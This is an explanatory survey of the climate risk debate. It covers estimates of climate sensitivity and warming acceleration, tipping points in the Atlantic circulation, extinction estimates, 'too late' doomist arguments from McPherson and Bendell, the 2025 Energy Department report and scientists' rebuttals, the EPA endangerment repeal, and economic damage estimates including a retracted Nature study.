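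If he is right, climate sensitivity must also be higher than the standard 3°C. Scientists know how much the planet has warmed. They are less sure of the net push that caused it, which is the heating from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from particles. Suppose that the gases push with a strength of 4 and the particles push back with 1, leaving 3. If the particles really push back with 2, only 2 is left, and the same warming came from two-thirds of the push. The climate would then be one and a half times as sensitive, or 4.5°C instead of 3°C. (These strengths are invented round numbers.)

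Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, say with more than 99% confidence that climate sensitivity is substantially above 3°C. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on ships. Among the latest climate models, for example, those with high sensitivity better reproduce the seasonal pattern of clouds outside the tropics.

Other climate scientists have disputed both claims. Michael Mann cited a 2024 study that found no sign of acceleration, and he and the atmospheric scientist Ken Caldeira pointed to Hausfather's finding that recent temperatures fit existing models, as reported in Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025).

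The evidence on acceleration has since moved towards Hansen's view. The statistician Grant Foster and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun from the temperature record and found warming of about 0.35°C per decade since 2015, according to Open Magazine's *Is Global Warming Speeding Up?* (2026). William Ripple and colleagues put the rate at 0.36°C since 2010, in a report that Desdemona Despair reprinted as *Seven of 16 planetary vital signs are at record extremes, scientists report* (2026). A paper from October 2026 gives 0.40°C for 2011–2025. Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, urges caution about this figure because the years before 2011 include a spell of slow warming and the years after include a very large El Niño. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler has said it would take perhaps 30 years of data to be sure.

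Lenssen (2026) points out in *How robust is our accelerometer?* that the raw temperature record still shows no detectable acceleration in warming. The acceleration appears only after researchers subtract natural swings, which they can't do perfectly. But Foster, commenting under the article, wrote that nobody he knows still believes in the old rate of just under 0.2°C per decade. The low estimate is now about 0.24°C per decade. From today's long-term average of about 1.4°C, the world would pass 2°C around 2050 at that rate and around 2041 at 0.40°C per decade.

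Faster warming doesn't necessarily mean higher sensitivity, though. Lenssen excluded climate models that warm unusually fast or slowly and found that warming in the rest also sped up, from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. The range of their results contains the observed temperatures. If models of ordinary sensitivity already produce this speed-up, it is weak evidence for high sensitivity. It is also weak evidence against high sensitivity, because the range is wide.

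The next year or two will not settle the question. Hausfather's statistical model gives about 1.61°C for 2027, and Hansen expects about 1.7°C, according to the Substack writer justdean. That gap is about as large as the difference between temperature datasets.

The IPCC puts the likely range of climate sensitivity at 2.5 to 4°C. Kemp and colleagues say the IPCC gives an 18% chance of sensitivity above 4.5°C. That looks too high, because the likely range leaves only about a third of the probability for values below 2.5°C and above 4°C combined. A sensitivity of 4.5°C is a real possibility, but most climate scientists consider it a bad case, while Hansen treats it as his central estimate.

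### Tipping points and the Atlantic

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own, and may not change back even if the planet cools. For example, Kemp and colleagues cite a modelling study in which warming of about 2°C sets off the irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

The Atlantic overturning circulation shows how a threshold can arise. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Rain and melting ice from Greenland dilute the northern water, which makes it lighter and slows the sinking. A slower current carries less salt north, so the water there becomes fresher still.

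In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel captured this with two boxes of water, one in the south and one in the north. In a simplified version, the temperature difference alone would drive a flow of strength A. The salt difference S works against it, so the flow is q = A − B × S, where B is a constant. Fresh water arrives in the north at a rate F, and the current carries it away, so that S = F ÷ q. Putting the two together gives:

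q² − A × q + B × F = 0

q = ½ × (A + √(A² − 4 × B × F))

When F exceeds A² ÷ 4B, the number under the square root is negative, and no northward flow can balance the fresh water.

| Fresh water, as a share of the critical amount | Strength of the flow, compared with no fresh water |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% |
| Above 100% | The northward flow collapses |

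Going halfway to the threshold reduces the flow by only 15%, and the last tenth of the way reduces it by about the same amount. A straight line drawn through the early decline would therefore show the current lasting much longer than it does. Once the flow shuts down in this model, it restarts only when the extra fresh water is completely gone, not when it falls back below the critical amount.

The real Atlantic is more complicated than two boxes. For example, winds over the Southern Ocean help pull deep water back to the surface, which may keep some circulation going. In 2021 the IPCC expected the circulation to weaken this century, but had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Hansen takes the danger more seriously, and says a shutdown and a large rise in sea level may be the most important climate issues. A collapse would cool northern Europe and shift tropical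 rains, which many farmers depend on.

The disaster researcher Ilan Kelman called the use of the idea in *Climate Endgame* "uncritical". *Reply to Kelman* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) answered that a robust body of research supports the idea. Other scientists, including Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, find the term itself confusing.

Criticism of the term "tipping point" has some merit, because the term covers very different things. An ice sheet that passes its threshold may take centuries or longer to melt, while a shift in clouds could warm the whole planet quickly. In one speculative simulation cited in *Climate Endgame*, certain cloud layers break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding about 8°C of warming. The public may also take the term to mean a single date after which everything is lost.

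Scientists sometimes encourage this confusion. Lenton and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the time left to prevent tipping "could already have shrunk towards zero" (quoted in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*). *Runaway Climate* (Hansen, 2026) refers to a "point of no return". The confusion is a good reason to name the system, the threshold and the speed each time, but not to doubt that thresholds exist.

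### How likely is extinction?

Some of the lowest estimates come from philosophers who study threats to humanity's survival. Toby Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of directly causing extinction or collapse. William MacAskill finds it hard to see how even 7 to 10°C of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. John Halstead, who wrote a long report on the subject in 2022, also thinks warming is very unlikely to cause extinction.

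Davidson and Kemp object that Ord and MacAskill replaced a hard question with an easier one. Ord asked whether warming would make all land uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make farming impossible. Neither answer accounts for wars, epidemics or failed states, and neither philosopher used a method that others could repeat.

Forecasting contests have produced higher estimates. A group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, put the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300. But superforecasters in a later contest put the chance of extinction from *all* causes at 1%, so a 1% risk from climate change alone would leave almost nothing for other causes. Davidson and Kemp don't trust either number. Forecasters do well on narrow questions up to a year ahead, and nobody knows whether they can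 tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.0001%.

These objections show that the estimates are unreliable, but not that they are too low. Kemp's side has no alternative estimate. Some of the physical evidence has also become more reassuring. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity makes the highest temperatures less likely, though feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost remain uncertain.

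Extinction would also require everyone to die, including people in cool, rich and remote places. Billions of people could die without humanity coming close to extinction. So one can accept Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate and still agree with Kemp that scientists should study how warming could kill a quarter of humanity. If the chance of that were 1%, an illustrative figure, the expected toll would be about 20 million deaths.

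## The view that it is already too late

Kemp and his co-authors want scientists to study collapse because it might happen. A smaller group of writers and campaigners think it certainly will, or almost certainly. Critics call them doomists, and they often sum up their own view as "it's too late". That phrase can mean at least three things:

- The physics is past saving. Warming now feeds itself, so cutting emissions would make little difference.
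- Politics won't act in time. Cuts would work, but governments won't make them soon enough.
- Grief is a fitting response. People have lost so much already, or are so sure to lose it, that they should mourn and stop pretending otherwise.

Climate scientists can test the claim about physics. The claim about politics is a forecast of what governments and voters will do. The claim about grief is a view on how to live with loss, and no measurement could settle it. People who refute one of these claims often think they have refuted all three.

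### Guy McPherson and extinction by 2026

Guy McPherson, an emeritus professor of natural resources and ecology at the University of Arizona, makes the most extreme version of the claim about physics. In *On Imminent Human Extinction*, he told the economist Rajani Kanth (2018) that there would be "no humans on Earth by 2026".

He gave Kanth three main reasons. Nearly all the IPCC's scenarios rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale, which nobody knows how to do. Sulphate pollution shades the planet, so if industry stopped, temperatures would jump too fast for crops to adapt. And the species that people depend on are dying out. He expected more than 450 nuclear power plants to melt down once societies collapsed, perhaps killing all other life.

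Aerosol pollution does shade the Earth, and losing that shade would warm it, but McPherson ignores the methane that would disappear from the air at the same time. Hausfather's best estimate is that halting all emissions would cause a slight cooling rather than a jump in temperature.

McPherson has moved his date several times. He told Kanth that he started with the conventional idea of about 100 years, then shifted to 2050, 2035, 2030 and finally 2025, though a few people might survive a little longer. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) point out in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* that he had also predicted that civilisation would end by 2018 and that warming would kill much of humanity by 2020. In March 2018 he said most people would be gone before 2026, according to Newshub's *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon* (2018), but as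 of December 2026 more than 8 billion people are alive.

Kanth asked McPherson what would prove him wrong, short of the world not ending. McPherson answered that the trends he had listed would have to reverse. He also thought that any error in his evidence probably made the outlook too optimistic. By these standards, a missed date could only lead him to set a new one.

Even people who expect societies to break down disown him. The Post Carbon Institute, an American group that has long warned of collapse, mocked him as an "extinction enthusiast" in a podcast episode, Resilience's *How to Lose Friends and Demoralize People* (2023). Issues & Insights, which opposes climate action, lists him with Al Gore and the UN secretary-general in *Humanity Has Only A Few More Months To Live* (2026) as proof that climate warnings always fail. But the IPCC never forecast anything like extinction by 2026,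 so his failed forecast counts only against him and those who relied on him.

### Jem Bendell's argument

Jem Bendell of the University of Cumbria in England wrote the most influential text arguing that it is already too late. He is a management scholar, not a climate scientist, and spent a couple of months reading recent climate research. A journal's reviewers wanted major changes to his paper, and one asked him not to dishearten readers by calling collapse inevitable. Bendell refused, and his institute published the paper in July 2018. Readers downloaded it more than half a million times within a year, and the protest movement Extinction Rebellion included a chapter by him in its handbook.

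Bendell (2018), in *Deep Adaptation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The climate is changing faster than the IPCC predicted, and in a non-linear way, so the effects no longer keep step with emissions.
2. Changes like these feed themselves and are probably unstoppable. As Arctic sea ice melts, for example, the dark water absorbs more sunlight, and the warmth may release methane frozen in the seabed.
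3. Emissions cuts, carbon removal and attempts to cool the planet artificially will come too late or do too little.
4. Uncontrolled warming will ruin harvests and bring hunger, disease and war, in rich countries as well as poor ones.
5. So societies will collapse in the near term.

Bendell therefore wants people to prepare by asking what they most want to keep (resilience), what they must give up, such as homes on threatened coasts (relinquishment), and which older ways of living they could bring back (restoration). He later added reconciliation, by which he means making peace with one another and with death.

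### Which steps fail

Nicholas and his co-authors belonged to Extinction Rebellion and similar groups, and agreed with Bendell that governments were failing. They mainly disputed the claim that warming is now self-sustaining.

On sea ice, Bendell relied on the British scientist Peter Wadhams, who had predicted ice-free Arctic summers by 2018. Wadhams also expected the loss of ice to add 50% to the warming from carbon dioxide, or about 0.4°C. In 2020 the ice still lasted through the summer. Other research puts the extra warming from ice-free summers at 0.15 to 0.2°C, and about half of that has already happened.

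The methane claim was weaker still. The fear was that up to 50 billion tonnes would escape within a few years, enough to raise the amount of methane in the air twelvefold. Arctic permafrost and seabeds now release 2 to 10 million tonnes a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuel use. At that Arctic rate, 50 billion tonnes would take at least 5,000 years to escape. Bendell objected that few instruments measure methane over the Arctic Ocean, so scientists could be missing something. The shortage of measurements is a fair reason not to rule out a large release, but it doesn't make one likely.

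Nicholas and colleagues also accused Bendell of treating "non-linear" as if it meant "unstoppable". They pointed out that a person's growth is also non-linear, and that projecting a newborn's growth rate forward would wrongly predict a height of 100 feet in old age.

Bendell was more accurate about the speed of warming. His critics were right that temperatures had stayed within the range of the models, but he quoted a forecast that the world would reach 1.5°C around 2030 and 2°C by 2045, which is close to what Hausfather now expects if recent rates continue. This warming is fast but not runaway, because temperatures would still roughly stop rising once emissions reached net zero.

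Bendell's argument is least developed where it links warming to collapse. He vividly describes empty taps and the fear of violent death, but hardly explains how a country would reach that point. The most specific mechanism he mentions is McPherson's chain of nuclear meltdowns. Nicholas and colleagues answered that even 450 accidents on the scale of Chernobyl would come nowhere near wiping out humanity, though they still thought some form of collapse plausible if governments fail to make enormous emissions cuts.

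Bendell published a revised edition on 27 July 2020, thirteen days after the critique and exactly two years after the original. In 2018, Bendell had opened by telling readers that they faced "an inevitable near term social collapse". The new edition calls it "what I believe to be" an inevitable collapse. Other changes in the abstract go the same way:

| | Bendell, 2018 | Bendell, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
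| Starting point for the advice | "social collapse is now inevitable" | "societal collapse is now likely, inevitable or already unfolding" |
| Conclusion about collapse | "now inevitable in the near term" | "should now be a central concern for everyone" |

He added that the paper "does not prove the inevitability of such collapse". He now tied Wadhams' extra 50% to an Arctic that is free of ice all year, and acknowledged that other scientists expect less. He reported finding no evidence either way on the meltdowns.

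His personal view was still "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". He says that people, himself included, pick a scenario partly based on the story they choose to live with. This is candid, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to share his conclusion.

In his later essay *Staying Curious During Collapse*, Bendell accused his critics of attacking a straw man. He noted that Nicholas had signed a newspaper letter as an affiliate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and suggested that the nuclear industry gains when people ignore the more pessimistic interpretations of climate science. The affiliation might be a reason to check what Nicholas wrote about reactors, but it has no bearing on how fast sea ice melts.

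### Too late for politics

The view that it is too late can also rest on doubt that governments will act, whether or not the physical claims in *Deep Adaptation* are true. The American novelist Jonathan Franzen made this case in *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, a *New Yorker* essay of September 2019. He argued that staying below 2°C would require every big polluting country to shut down much of its energy and transport system, spend vast sums without wasting them, and persuade voters to accept high taxes and a plainer life. He could not imagine all of this happening. Franzen still favoured cutting emissions because it would buy time, but he also wanted people to prepare for disasters and try to save particular things they love, such as a community or a wild place.

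Most of the IPCC authors whom Wynes and colleagues surveyed share Franzen's forecast that warming will exceed 2°C. Franzen went wrong in treating 2°C as a point of no return, after which the size of the overshoot hardly matters in the long run. That physical claim is poorly supported. Without it, people who expect warming to pass 2°C still have a reason to try to limit it to 2.1°C.

David Suzuki, a broadcaster and Canada's best-known environmentalist, came to a similar view after decades of campaigning. "It's too late," he told Legree (2025) in *‘It’s too late’*, arguing that governments could have prevented the problem by acting on the warnings of a 1988 conference. The following week he told CBC News that he hadn't entirely given up. According to Stringer-Holden (2025), in *No, David Suzuki hasn’t given up on the climate fight*, he now thinks people should focus less on forcing change through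 legal, political and economic systems and do more in their own communities. Few Canadians think it is too late; Ross, in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, puts the share at 11 to 12%.

Suzuki varies in what he thinks it is too late to do. In Ricochet's *David Suzuki refuses to give young people hopium about the future*, he says it is too late to save most living species and to stop the world from heating further. Some further heating is certain because people are still emitting. The claim that most species will be lost is far stronger and needs its own evidence.

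Whether governments will fail on climate change depends on the goal. They will probably fail to keep warming below 2°C, but nobody has shown that they are bound to let societies collapse.

### Grief and "post-doom"

Michael Dowd, an American minister who died in 2023, cared less about forecasts. After years of campaigning on climate change, he had concluded by 2019 that nobody could halt the collapse of civilisation. He coined the word "post-doom" for the calm, gratitude and care for the people nearby that may follow once a person has grieved and accepted this. Dowd described this outlook as free of hope, which he considered a good thing. He recorded more than fifty conversations about it with writers, activists and clergy.

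Adrian Ivakhiv, who has studied religion, argues in *Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020) that Bendell's movement is a spiritual one, and that people who argue over its data, for or against, can miss this. Nicholas and colleagues wrote that they shared the movement's feelings of grief but objected to building a community on false premises.

By a figure that Bendell cites, about half the world's coral reefs have died in 30 years, and people can mourn them without believing anything about Arctic methane. But grief can also rest on a false forecast, as it did for people who spent the past decade mourning the extinction of humanity in 2026.

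### Whether despair stops people from acting

The usual objection to all these writers is that they discourage people. Nicholas and colleagues argued that if collapse were inevitable, protesting against governments that were about to fall would make no sense.

Bendell replies that despair often comes before change, as it can after a bereavement or a terminal diagnosis. When he asked his mature students to treat collapse as inevitable, he saw creativity and less concern for convention, not apathy. He considers the label "doomism" an insult, since the end of consumer societies would not be doom for the hundreds of millions of people who suffer under them. Bense, in *In Deep Adaptation's Focus on Societal Collapse, a Hopeful Call to Action*, found followers who were moved by a "deep love for this planet". Nicholas and colleagues accepted that Bendell's paper energises some people. In *From frustration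 to action*, Greenpeace Canada similarly concluded that Suzuki's interview was a relief for some people and might push others into apathy.

Bendell's students had chosen his course and had a supportive teacher, so their reactions are a poor guide to how strangers would respond to a headline. It also matters what kind of action people take. Dowd preferred small, local kindnesses to protest. A Facebook group for Bendell's followers discouraged discussion of cutting emissions, although Bendell calls such cuts "more critical than ever". One of the Extinction Rebellion protesters who blocked a London Underground train in 2019, against the wishes of most of the movement, reportedly cited McPherson.

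Some writers now present certainty of collapse as the best way to get people to act. In *Climate communication is irrationally optimistic* (Resilience, 2026), the journalist Theresa Leisgang and her co-author Gerriet Schwen complain that hopeful climate stories hide how bad things are. They treat collapse as certain and ask how to make people more determined. They base their project on *Climate Endgame*, though Kemp and his co-authors never said that collapse was certain.

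In *Good News*, Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, attacks newspapers for reporting in 2026 that scientists had dropped their most extreme scenario. He takes Hansen's climate sensitivity of 4.5°C and concludes that the world will be 4.5°C warmer by about 2060, when he expects carbon dioxide to have doubled. But sensitivity measures eventual warming, which takes centuries to arrive in full. Even at 0.40°C per decade, the fastest of the recent estimates, warming would reach only about 2.8°C by 2060. Hallam also says, without giving evidence, that extinction is "locked in" above 5°C, and invites readers to a video call to start organising. An essay on RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, discussed him under the heading of alarmism and doomism and criticised a sustained, if presumably well-meant, misuse of science.

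### David Wallace-Wells

The American journalist David Wallace-Wells does not think it is too late, though people often put him in this camp. *The Uninhabitable Earth*, his 2017 article in *New York* magazine, described deadly heat, famine and war in a world that kept burning fossil fuels without restraint. In his 2019 book of the same name, he treats the amount of future warming as something people will decide and places McPherson on the fringe. By 2022 he was writing that the worst outcomes had become much less likely.

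More than a dozen scientists reviewed the article for the fact-checking site Climate Feedback and rated its overall credibility as low. Wallace-Wells had written, for example, that satellite data showed the planet warming more than twice as fast since 1998 as scientists had thought. Researchers had corrected one satellite record that had been running too low, which brought it closer to what thermometers already showed. Reviewers also thought he exaggerated the danger from thawing permafrost and said too little about how unlikely his worst cases were.

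Bendell cites the row over Wallace-Wells's article as an example of denial. He complains that critics such as Michael Mann asked whether the public should hear such things rather than whether they were true. Mann did worry about spreading hopelessness, but he also disputed the passages on satellites and methane. The magazine later revised the satellite passage and published an annotated version of the article with its sources.

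## The view that the danger is overstated

The scientists who gave Wallace-Wells's article a low rating still thought warming was dangerous. Other critics, who agree on little else, go further and say that the public has a badly exaggerated picture of the danger.

Judith Curry, John Christy and Steven Koonin, who helped write a 2025 report for the US Department of Energy, doubt that warming calls for strong policy at all. Bjorn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, accept the risk but rank other goals higher, especially fighting poverty and disease. The British geographer Mike Hulme and the American policy writer Ted Nordhaus want emissions to fall and object mainly to the language of catastrophe. All of them accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, though opponents often treat them as if they denied it.

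### The Energy Department report

Chris Wright, Donald Trump's energy secretary, assembled five authors in late March 2025 and wanted a draft by 28 May. Christy and Roy Spencer keep a satellite temperature record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Curry is a retired climate scientist from Georgia Tech, Koonin is a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Ross McKitrick is a Canadian economist. Wright wrote in the report's foreword that climate change is "a challenge—not a catastrophe", though the five say that nobody in government edited their conclusions.

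Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, make three main claims:

- Projections of warming are too high, because climate models run "hot" and researchers feed them implausibly high emissions.
- Most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend.
- Warming will probably do less economic damage than people think, and very aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good.

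The department gave the public 30 days to comment. In that time more than 85 scientists wrote a reply of over 400 pages, *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Its editors, Dessler and Kopp (2025), accuse the five of citing selectively, cherry-picking data and using faulty statistics or none.

| The five authors' claim | The scientists' reply |
|---|---|
| Models overestimate warming, for example in the US Corn Belt | The Corn Belt covers less than 1% of the planet, and farming and natural swings have offset warming there. Across the Northern Hemisphere, models are as likely to be too low as too high |
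| US tide gauges show no obvious acceleration in sea level rise | The five ran no statistical test. The global rate rose from about 2 mm a year in 1992 to 4.6 mm in 2024, and many US gauges show acceleration too |
| Hurricanes show no upward trend in US data | Nobody expected more hurricanes to make landfall. They have become stronger and wetter, and they intensify faster |
| US droughts show no upward trend | That is true only of low rainfall. Soils and rivers in the western US have become drier |
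| US heat extremes were worse in the 1930s | The 1930s were a temporary event in a small area. Record highs now fall more often than record lows |

The two sides disagree about hurricanes and drought partly because they use different measurements, and the scientists' measurements are better indicators of damage. The five made a statistical claim about sea level without doing a statistical analysis to support it.

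Dessler and Kopp also found a contradiction. In one chapter the five argue that the climate is not very sensitive to carbon dioxide. In another they discuss the recent jump in temperature and the drop in how much sunlight the planet reflects. One possible cause is that clouds strongly amplify warming, which would mean that sensitivity is high, as Hansen believes.

The two sides also disagree about the heatwave that hit western North America in June 2021. Portland reached 116°F (47°C), 9°F above its old record. Otto's group, World Weather Attribution, calculated that warming made the heatwave about 3.6°F hotter and at least 150 times more likely. Christy and colleagues prefer studies that put the human contribution at 1.4 to 2°F, and conclude that warming did not make the underlying weather pattern more likely.

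On either figure, a freak weather pattern caused most of the 9°F. But the same pattern brings higher temperatures in a warmer world, so 116°F has become more likely even if the pattern itself has not. Christy and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that nobody can reliably estimate the odds of an event so far outside the record.

Their use of death statistics has a similar weakness. They cite a study of 74 million deaths in 13 countries that attributed 7.4% to cold and only 0.4% to heat, and infer that warming saves lives on balance. The totals alone can't show this, because the net effect depends on how much warming changes each one. If, hypothetically, warming cut cold deaths by 5% and doubled heat deaths, cold deaths would fall by 0.37% of all deaths and heat deaths would rise by 0.4%, a small net increase. Christy and colleagues rightly stress that air conditioning has made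 Americans much safer. A day above 90°F raised the US death rate by 2.2% before 1960 and by 0.3% afterwards. Dessler and Kopp answer that many poor people can't afford air conditioning, even in the United States.

Carbon Brief asked dozens of climate scientists to check the report and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements. Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the review by the 85 looked like exactly the kind of discussion he had hoped for. Curry was less welcoming. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), she complained of "whining and posturing" from scientists and professional societies and said there had been very little serious criticism.

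In September 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published its own assessment, concluding that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute" (National Academies, 2025). The trends it identified in the United States include more hot extremes, heavier one-day rainfall and more severe wildfires. These findings contradict the Energy Department report, which described the weather as largely unchanged. The committee did not ask whether the harm justifies any particular policy, so someone could accept all its findings and still agree with Wright that climate change is not a catastrophe.

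### What became of the endangerment finding

The committee was responding to a legal fight over the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" allowed the agency to limit vehicle emissions under the Clean Air Act and supported most later federal climate rules.

The EPA's draft repeal of the endangerment finding cited the Energy Department report. E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* reports that the agency then removed its attacks on climate science. The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reports that the agency said in a footnote that it was not relying on the report's five authors, and that it called the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation". The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes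 that the agency made no new finding about harm, so the US government abolished its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles without officially concluding that greenhouse gases are safe.

Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a court motion by states, cities and environmental groups. According to the motion, a federal judge found that the five authors' group had violated transparency law, and the department disbanded the group.

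One of their arguments survived in another form. They had written that US policy would have "undetectably small direct impacts on the global climate", and the EPA argued that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose a source emits 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 3% of the world's total. At the IPCC's rate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, it adds 0.0006°C a year, or about 0.015°C in 25 years, which is too little for any thermometer network to detect.

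But the same reasoning would excuse every other 3% share of the world's emissions, and thirty-three such shares make up nearly all of them. Dessler and Kopp make this point when they write that only the cumulative effect of many actions can stabilise the climate.

Environmental and health groups have challenged the repeal and a September 2026 rule that ended most of the EPA's carbon limits for power plants. Neither case had produced a final decision by early December, according to *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026).

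### What 3°C would cost

Much of the argument that people overstate the danger depends on the share of world income that warming would destroy. Economists' estimates of that share vary enormously.

The lowest well-known estimates of economic damage from climate change come from models such as William Nordhaus's DICE, whose damage estimates draw on studies of particular harms, such as lower crop yields. In the 2023 version, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce global output by 3.1%. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner (2017) reanalysed the published estimates, removed duplicates, and arrived at 7 to 8%, or 9 to 10% when they included catastrophic risks.

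Other economists study how output changed in past hot and cool years. Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz (2020) did this for regions around the world. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) studied countries and found that economies grow fastest at an average temperature of about 13°C. The highest estimate of damage comes from a 2024 working paper by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, who linked output to swings in the temperature of the whole planet.

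The last column of this table shows average income in 2100 as a multiple of today's, assuming income would otherwise grow by 2% a year, to 4.3 times its current level.

| Estimate | Warming by 2100 | Income lost | Income in 2100 (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3°C | 3.1% | 4.2 |
| Howard and Sterner, without catastrophe | 3°C | 7–8% | 4.0 |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz | 3.5°C | 7–14% | 3.7–4.0 |
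| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | Over 4°C | 23% | 3.3 |
| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C | Over 50% | Under 2.2 |

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what happens after a hot year. If a heatwave ruins a harvest and the economy catches up the following year, warming lowers the *level* of income. If the lost income would have paid for machines and schools, the economy may stay smaller and fall further behind with each hot year, so that warming lowers *growth*. Because growth compounds, if warming cut it from 2% to 1.5% a year, income would rise only 3-fold by 2100 and end up 30% lower than it would have been at 2%.

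A 2012 study found an effect of this kind in poor countries, but Christy and colleagues say later work has not confirmed it. Economists still disagree, because the data are noisy and a slow recovery looks much like a permanent loss for the first few years.

Damage estimates also depend on whether a study uses local or global temperature. Studies of local temperature miss damage that spreads between countries, such as when a failed harvest in one raises food prices in another. Bilal and Känzig argue that global temperature also tracks extreme weather better. But there is only one global temperature record, so they have far less data than hundreds of separate regions would provide.

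Even on the most pessimistic estimate in the table, the average person in 2100 is about twice as rich as today. People who think the danger is overstated rely heavily on this projection, but it again assumes uninterrupted growth, and hot, poor countries could be ruined even if the average rises.

Christy and colleagues point out that in the old high-emissions scenario, income per person rises nearly 16-fold, so that even Africa and the Middle East become richer than the United States is now and could easily afford to adapt. This reasoning doesn't work for the newest high-emissions scenario, which assumes a poorer, divided world.

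### The retracted study

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. They estimated that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). They also projected that it would cut output in 2100 by 62% if emissions stayed high, far more than earlier research had found, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not*. A network of central banks and financial supervisors used the study to update its scenarios of climate damage, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

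In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. Hsiang and two colleagues showed that faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the 1990s had driven much of the result. Without Uzbekistan, the 62% loss fell to 23%, in line with Hsiang's earlier estimate.

The other critique was that the estimate was falsely precise. Kotz and his co-authors had data from more than 1,600 regions, but neighbouring regions share the same weather and recessions, so the data don't amount to 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Allowing for this made the range of possible losses much wider.

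The three authors fixed the data, changed their method and posted a new version, which lowered their estimate of income lost by mid-century from 19% to 17%. The changes went beyond what *Nature* allows in a correction, so they retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and said they would submit the new one for review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). In a statement to Retraction Watch, the PIK authors said they "broadly agree" with the critics about the errors. They still hold that warming does substantial economic damage that outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy.

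Pielke, in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, complained that *Nature* took more than 18 months to retract the paper after first learning of fatal flaws. The complaint is reasonable because banks were already using the numbers. The retraction removes one very high estimate but does not affect the others, and the critics who found the Uzbekistan error themselves expect large losses.

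### What such models leave out

Dessler and Kopp object to the Energy Department's economics mainly because it considers only outcomes in which things go better than most analysts expect. By the same logic, they write, nobody would buy insurance or keep an army in peacetime.

The American economist Martin Weitzman made the classic version of this argument. Damage models such as DICE assume that harm rises with the square of warming. Past evidence can test this assumption only for small amounts of warming, and many other curves fit that evidence equally well. In 2012 Weitzman proposed a curve that almost matches DICE at 3°C and then rises much more steeply.

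| Warming | Income lost, DICE (2023) | Income lost, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 3% | 3% |
| 4°C | 6% | 9% |
| 6°C | 12% | 50% |

DICE implies that a world 6°C warmer, hotter than any humans have lived in, would be only about 12% poorer. Few climate scientists believe this. Weitzman had no data for 6°C either, and his figure of 50% was a judgement of how bad such a world would be.

Projected warming has since fallen, which weakens this form of the argument. Hausfather's 90% range for warming by 2100 under current policies ends at 3.9°C, and the two curves differ by only 3 points at 4°C. The stronger version of the argument, which Kemp's group makes, is now about what 3 or 4°C might do to fragile societies. The damage curves largely leave out those effects.

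Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021) added tipping points to economic modelling of climate change and found that they raised the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25%, with a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Christy and colleagues conclude that tipping points don't justify major changes to such estimates. The 25% increase is modest, but someone buying insurance would care about the 10% chance that the cost more than doubles.

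### Lomborg and Gates on priorities

Lomborg accepts the low damage estimates and argues that some of the money for cutting emissions could be better spent elsewhere. In his 2020 book *False Alarm* he writes that the average person in 2100 would be 450% as rich as today without climate change and 434% as rich with it, a loss of 3.6%. He supports a modest carbon tax, much more research into clean energy, and spending on adaptation and economic development. He thinks deep, fast emissions cuts would cost more than the damage they prevent, and calculates that every dollar spent on the Paris Agreement would prevent only 11 cents of climate damage.

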